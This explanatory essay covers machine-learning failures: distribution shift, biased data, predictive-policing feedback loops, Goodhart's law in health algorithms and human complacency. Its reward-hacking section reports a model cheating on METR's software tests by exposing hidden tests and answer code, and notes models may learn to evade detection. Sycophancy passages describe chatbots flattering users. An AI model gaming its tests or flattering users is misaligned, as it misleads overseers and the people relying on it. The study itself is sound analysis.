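E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the model's error, E is an average, and 0 and 1 stand for the old and the new site. Z₀ and Z₁ are the average errors at the old and the new site for people with given inputs. The left side is the total increase in error. The part in round brackets is the increase due to a different mix of people, and the last part is the increase among people with the same inputs.

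For example, suppose a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at a hospital where 80% of patients are younger. Its overall error is 14%. At a second hospital, half the patients are older, and the model is wrong about 40% of them and still 10% of the younger ones, so its overall error is 25%. The older mix of patients alone would have raised the error to 20%, which accounts for six of the eleven added percentage points. The other five come from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

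The calculation works only for kinds of people found at both sites. If the first hospital never treated newborns, nobody can tell how well the model would have worked on them there. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relations on a shared population, which gives most weight to people who are common in both datasets. They count poor performance on rare or unseen people separately.

The parts need different repairs. In one of their experiments, a model used census data to predict whether people had jobs. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, accuracy on the general population was 66%, and adding data on people of all ages raised it to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the researchers raised accuracy from 69% to 80% by giving more weight to the older people already in the data, without surveying anyone new.

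Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Its accuracy fell by an average of 6.1% between an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. The analysis pointed to one variable, the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup, so the difference in extraction passes the counterfactual test for a cause. Differences between the patients would also have been a plausible explanation, but accepting it would have left the data error uncorrected.

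The split depends on which variables someone has recorded. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model on people in West Virginia and left out their education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between input and outcome. When the researchers added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so the apparent change in the relation came largely from the difference in education between the two populations. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out that the division is even harder for images, because noise that changes a picture often also makes its correct label less clear.

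*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a stepwise procedure for explaining a drop in a credit-risk model's performance. It tests first whether a different mix of borrowers explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever is left to deterioration of the model itself. That last step needs caution, because the remainder could also include the effect of an undiscovered data error.

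### Monitoring a model that changes what doctors do

A hospital usually needs to know its own patients' true outcomes to split a drop in performance into its parts. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) addresses the harder problem of estimating a change in performance from new data without known outcomes, which requires assumptions about how the data have changed.

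Even known outcomes can be misleading once a model is in use, because the model can influence them. In the 2026 evaluation of Epic's new sepsis model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to do both, and so help produce the evidence that it was correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model was introduced, so a large effect is unlikely. However, all four sites had already used alerts from the old model, so the comparison can't show what happens when a hospital first introduces alerts. The researchers describe a model's influence on recorded outcomes as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

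The results also show why each hospital needs its own check. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, even though every site had adjusted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied the higher threshold from another hospital could miss many more cases than expected. Hospitals nonetheless commonly install such tools without validating them locally. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

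## How do skewed data and feedback loops cause failures?

Checking a model against local records can't reveal an error that the records also contain. If doctors at a hospital have missed a disease in women for years, a model that copies their diagnoses will look accurate in any test that treats those diagnoses as correct. A system can also help create the records used to judge or retrain it, as Epic's sepsis alerts may do. These problems have different causes and need different fixes, although people often call them all "biased data".

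### Three ways data can mislead

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because it learns from human assessors' ratings and the new ratings are as skewed as the old ones.

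The smile detector had too few examples of one group, a problem Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Even a representative sample can have this problem, because a group that is 5% of the population will be only 5% of the sample. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million pictures, about 45% of the images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A program trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India and Pakistan than in those from North America and Western Europe.

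The hiring model has measurement bias because the ratings it uses as a proxy for ability measure ability differently for men and women. Collecting more data averages out random errors but doesn't remove systematic ones. Suppose the workers in two factory halls make ten mistakes a week each, but inspectors catch eight in one hall and four in the other. After a year, the records show 416 mistakes against 208. Another ten years of records would make it look more certain that one hall is twice as careless. Hospitals can make a similar error if they use past spending on patients to measure how ill those patients are.

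Historical bias occurs when data accurately describe a state of affairs that people don't want a system to reproduce. In 2018, women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have matched the facts, but Google chose to show a higher share. More data can't settle whether that was right, because the disagreement is about what the search results are for.

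Amazon's abandoned hiring tool probably combined several of these problems. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained the program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other signs of gender, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The shortage of women among past applicants reflected the industry, but if the program also learned from recruiters' earlier choices, it may have copied their prejudices too. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so it is unclear whether it kept anyone from getting a job.

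### Error rates in face recognition

The best-known evidence of underrepresentation in data is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Suresh and Guttag think the errors probably arose because the training data had too few darker-skinned women, and point out that the usual tests were unlikely to expose them. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common test set and 4.4% in another, so a program could misclassify a third of those images and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

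All three companies released new versions within a year, and a follow-up audit found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft attributed its improvement partly to broader training data.

Police use face recognition for a harder task, finding one person among many. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which again suggests that training data matter.

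In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each photograph's similarity to the face being searched, and police can set a minimum score for the photographs it returns. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second group was false.

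| Threshold | Correct matches found, all groups | Searches with a false match: white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search was over 100 times as likely to return a false match for a Black person as for a white person. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more correct matches. It found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory's 2023 test of another company's algorithm also showed more false matches and a racial imbalance at lower thresholds.

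The National Physical Laboratory measured error rates but did not investigate their causes, so skewed training data are a plausible but unestablished cause. The effect of the threshold is much clearer, because the algorithm and the images stayed the same when the threshold changed. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

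The choice of whom to search for also affects who is falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4% when the searches covered each ethnic group and gender equally. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, complains that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has bought a new algorithm and says that tests found "no statistically significant" bias in it.

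### A feedback loop in an urn

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the inputs it later learns from or acts on. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. Police then patrol those places, find crimes there and add them to the records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, but nobody records crimes in the other district that day.

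Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more often. The next new ball will be for A with a probability of 60%, which would raise A's share to 61/101, and for B with a probability of 40%, which would lower A's share to 60/101. A's expected share is therefore:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.60

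The same calculation applies after every later ball, so A's average share of the patrols stays at 60%. In any single city, A's share will drift a little and then settle, usually between 50% and 70%. If the urn starts with only six balls for A and four for B, the first few draws matter much more, and B ends up with most of the patrols about a quarter of the time. Either way, the process never reveals that the districts are alike, though an officer who chose between them by tossing a fair coin every day would eventually find out.

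Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds *a* balls for A and *b* for B, the probability that the next new ball is for B is:

11*b* / (10*a* + 11*b*)

When both areas have the same number of balls, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being B's. B therefore tends to gain balls faster, which brings it more patrol visits and still more balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

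The drift can be very slow, because each new ball changes the mix less than the one before. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, it will typically hold about 7,000 balls before B's share reaches 60% and more than a trillion before it reaches 90%. The drift is faster in systems that discard old records. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round, using estimates of drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods. By the end of 1,000 simulated days, this version was sending all patrols to the neighbourhood that should have received 56.7% of them.

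Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the urn weights reports and officers' discoveries equally, and the reports reflect the true crime rates, B's share in the example settles at 53.6% instead of 100%. The error is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the crime goes on record only if the two balls have different colours. In the city with 60 and 40 balls, if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district, the probability of a new record is:

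- for A: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.4%
- for B: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 2.4%

New records now arrive at the same rate from both districts and gradually outweigh the uneven initial records. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts wastes less data. Both methods assume that officers find crime at its true rate in either district. If officers in district A search more people per visit, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

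### What happened with real patrols?

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated such a loop with police records from Oakland, California. They compared drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that each targeted patrol would uncover 20% more crime, the algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime occurred in the targeted areas.

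The 20% was an assumption, and critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. She adds that records of other crimes also depend on where police look and who calls them.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, a random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the 20 small target areas on the map given to officers. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, most of which come from victims. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the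 algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but the areas it chose also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show whether arrests were biased under both methods, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions for less than a year. Any effect of the algorithm's patrols on crime records would also have affected the analysts' days. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that PredPol's founders conducted the study.

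The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found that the neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it did not. Real differences in crime, uneven reporting or a feedback loop could produce this pattern, and it is not possible to distinguish between these causes from the predictions alone.

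Whether a loop grows or fades depends partly on how patrols affect the crime figures. The urn model assumes that patrols only discover crime, but they can also deter it. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large American jurisdiction where a change in PredPol's settings moved the target areas for reasons unrelated to local crime. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas. If software learns from such crimes, a patrol makes the same place less likely to be targeted again. Jabri also found signs that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers often discover themselves. Software that learned from those would tend to send patrols back. Racial disparities in arrests rose for traffic incidents and serious violent crime, so patrols can have unequal effects even without a runaway loop.

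Replacing the software with an older method may not solve the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with conventional hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many recent crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, and in some scenarios the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. The simulation assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023.

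### Loops in conversations and markets

A feedback loop can also form within a single conversation. A chatbot's answer depends on the earlier messages, and the user's next message depends on that answer. If the chatbot agrees with a false idea, the user becomes more confident in it, and the conversation contains more text supporting the idea for the chatbot to build on.

The New York Times reported in 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him each time. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had not been part of the conversation and answered that the theory was very unlikely to be true. One case can't show how common such feedback loops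 are. Models' tendency to flatter users, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, probably makes the loops stronger.

Automated traders can form a feedback loop with one another even if none of them learns anything. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report by two US regulators describes a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts for an investment fund. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The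 loop wasn't the only cause, since investors were already nervous and a British trader later admitted to placing deceptive orders.

### Is "biased data" a root cause?

Lum and Isaac argue that in cases like these "the problem resides with the data, not the algorithm". One of their examples is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate flu cases and overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Many attribute the errors to changes in Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who didn't have flu. If that explanation is right, the data were misleading because of a decision about another Google product.

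Suresh and Guttag object that "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone find a solution. The urn model supports their objection, because its rule for linking records to patrols can end up sending nearly every patrol to one district even when the initial records match the true crime rates. Semsar and colleagues describe a similar dispute in their literature review. Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data after two different models in their simulation of policing in Bogotá overlooked crime in districts where victims rarely report it. Chapman and colleagues showed that PredPol's method could create hot spots out of randomly distributed crime, and they blamed the model. But the hot spots didn't appear when Chapman's team removed the feedback, which suggests that neither the data nor the model was enough to produce them alone.

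Skewed data often cause a failure only in combination with a decision about how to use them, which a fault tree would show as an AND gate. Both are then causes, and calling one the root cause draws attention away from the other. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a crime-prediction algorithm in Chicago, notes widespread disagreement about how to respond to evidence of algorithmic bias. Such disagreement is to be expected if the same evidence can be a reason to correct the records, change the software or police the city differently.

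Repairing the data helps when the sample is the problem. Darker-skinned women benefited when companies improved their gender classifiers, and a model that predicted employment did better once its training data included older people. Repair also helps when someone knows how the records became skewed, as with the corrected urn. Adding data from the same faulty measurement doesn't help, so ten more years of arrests would not have shown Oakland's police where people use drugs. Some failures can be reduced without changing the data. British police could have avoided all the false matches in the National Physical Laboratory's test by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, but they would also have lost about seven in every 100 correct matches.

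## What goes wrong when a system optimises a substitute for the real goal?

When a goal is hard to measure, developers have to use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, because a machine-learning system needs something definite to predict or maximise. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients will need the most care next year, but its records show only what it spent on each patient last year. Those records can be accurate and still be a poor measure of future need. Developers usually pick a proxy that has tracked the goal well in the past, but selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for everything else that raises it.

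### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the highest scores partly reflect lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
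- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal at ordinary values but not at extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings become a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' marks hasn't taught them anything.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In colonial India, the British supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

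The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company ranks a large pool of applicants by a test score M, which is the sum of their true ability G and an error X. Ability and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, so each has a variance of 100. The average ability of applicants with a given score is then:

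E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = M × 100 / (100 + 100) = M / 2

Ability and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the points by which a high score exceeds the mean. The top 1% of applicants score about 37.7 points above the mean, but their ability is only about 18.8 points above it, so the company gets half the gain it expects. It still does fairly well, since even a perfect test would have yielded only 26.7 points.

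Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is the least harmful of the four because a higher score still means higher expected ability. A company that knows the size of the error can lower its expectations to match.

Rare but enormous errors in the proxy are more dangerous than normally distributed ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, but that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values. Suppose 1,000 computer programs range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and their scores match their quality except that a bug adds 1,000 points to ten of them at random. Those ten get the highest scores, but their average quality is only about 50, while the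 next ten average more than 99.

### Health costs instead of health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so they use algorithms to choose candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

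Among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

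The error came from using cost to measure need. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including discrimination, lower trust in the health care system, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance. Cost therefore reflected both illness and access to care, so selecting patients with high costs also favoured those with good access. Unlike the random error in the applicants' test, this error consistently disadvantaged Black patients.

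The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near the threshold were equally healthy. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used the patients' recorded illnesses, which a real algorithm would have to predict. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they had to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each one ranked highest.

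| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected, and that group still accounted for most of the costs that the first algorithm had captured. Nothing else in the training changed, so this is unusually strong evidence that the choice of target caused the difference.

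The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with a mixture of predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on stored data, so the result doesn't show how enrolment changed in hospitals.

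New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem, and UnitedHealth defended the algorithm (Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). US senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden also asked federal agencies about bias in health care algorithms (Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

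### The GPT-4o update

A system can go wrong by predicting the wrong quantity, but developers can also train a chatbot to produce whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

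OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who compared it with the old model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process didn't test for. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

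The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to that first account, the cause was too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer immediately, but may need weeks to find out whether it was good advice. The comparison with users had a further weakness, because its measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by agreeing with people, a test that counts approval will show an improvement.

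OpenAI's explanation is plausible but less certain than the one for the health algorithm. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish a comparison that removed only the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such problems even if the user comparisons look good.

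### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. GPT-4o could raise its ratings only by pleasing users, but an AI model that writes and runs programs can sometimes tamper with the test itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes active manipulation of a proxy for the real goal as entirely plausible in later models, though not expected in its own experiments because the models there weren't capable enough.

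In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests so often that evaluators struggled to measure its abilities. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, gave the model a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

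METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
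| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The highest counts finding the answer key as doing the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. By contrast, METR had estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

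The evaluation shows that the model cheated, but not how it learned to. It probably learned because training rewarded similar exploits that an automatic scorer failed to detect. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

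The amount of cheating detected is itself a proxy for honesty. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Penalising suspicious passages could teach a model to leave them out and cheat anyway, and the developers would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

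### If every measure is a proxy, does this explain anything?

The proxy differs from the goal in any failed system and in most successful ones, so that difference alone does not explain a failure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an early version of the four categories, makes the related argument that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional form will be very broad.

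The objection is right about explanations that stop there. A useful explanation also includes what else influenced the proxy and a prediction of what would happen if someone changed the proxy. The explanation for the health algorithm has both. Access to care also influenced cost, so cost predictions would look accurate while the gap in illness remained, and a different target should narrow the gap. If Black and white patients with the same illnesses had cost the same, this explanation would have been false, and researchers would have had to look for another cause.

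The usual ways of checking a measure can miss this problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it is well measured and reliably predicts health care use. The test would not have checked whether equally ill people have the same costs.

### Spotting the gap before release

A developer can start by listing what could raise the score without serving the goal. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can often answer that question by measuring the goal more directly on a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible targets on data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those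 available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased target.

It also helps to hold back a second measure that is not used in training or selection. If the company in the earlier example gave its chosen applicants another test with its own independent error, they would score about 18.8 points above the mean instead of 37.7, and the company would discover its mistake before hiring anyone. For a chatbot, the second measure could be expert ratings of whether it corrects users who are wrong. Developers can repeat the comparison during training and stop if the reward keeps rising while the second measure falls.

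Gradual divergence is easier to catch this way than a sudden break. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes beyond the familiar range. Reading the highest-scoring outputs by hand is a sensible precaution because a scoring bug like the one worth 1,000 points would show up there first. With coding agents, developers should also check whether the agent can access the hidden tests or the program that calculates its score.

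Some gaps between the substitute and the real goal will still appear only once the system is in use. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong form of the law may affect almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment in which it operates. For example, a fixed set of test questions can show whether a chatbot flatters people today, but not what its users will ask for after months of flattery.

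## Why do human supervisors miss or mishandle automation errors?

Many organisations ask a person to watch the system and step in when it makes errors that remain after testing. Waymo's remote staff do this, as did the specialists who checked every retinal image in Thailand's screening programme. Supervising is difficult because the person has to notice a rare error, understand it and correct it, sometimes within seconds. Supervisors also get less practice as the system becomes more reliable.

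*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to do the rest and monitor the machine. Manual skills deteriorate without use, but operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

A person taking over also needs situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone taking over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time.

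### Complacency

Bainbridge wrote that nobody can effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She cited Norman Mackworth, who had asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. People still noticed about three quarters of the jumps, so this experiment doesn't fully support Bainbridge's description of such monitoring as "humanly impossible". However, the pointer jumped far more often than most automated systems fail, so the experiment may understate how hard it is to notice their failures.

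Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system by a person who expects it to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it in a simplified flight simulator, where participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system looked after the engine gauges. Participants noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In another experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the failures.

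The failures were therefore visible enough, but people with several tasks watched the gauges less closely once the automation seemed predictable. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this and later research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, appears mainly when people have competing tasks, and does not go away with simple practice.

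Complacency can cancel out part of the benefit of a better system. If a system produces N outputs with an error rate of e, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the number that get through is N × e × (1 − c). The catch rates below are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer:

| Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
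|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The system in the second row makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by less than three quarters. It is still the better system for any given output, but companies tend to use reliable systems more. Beyond 3,750 outputs, more errors get through in total than with the old system at 1,000 outputs.

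### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that told them when to act. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

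Professionals make similar errors. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

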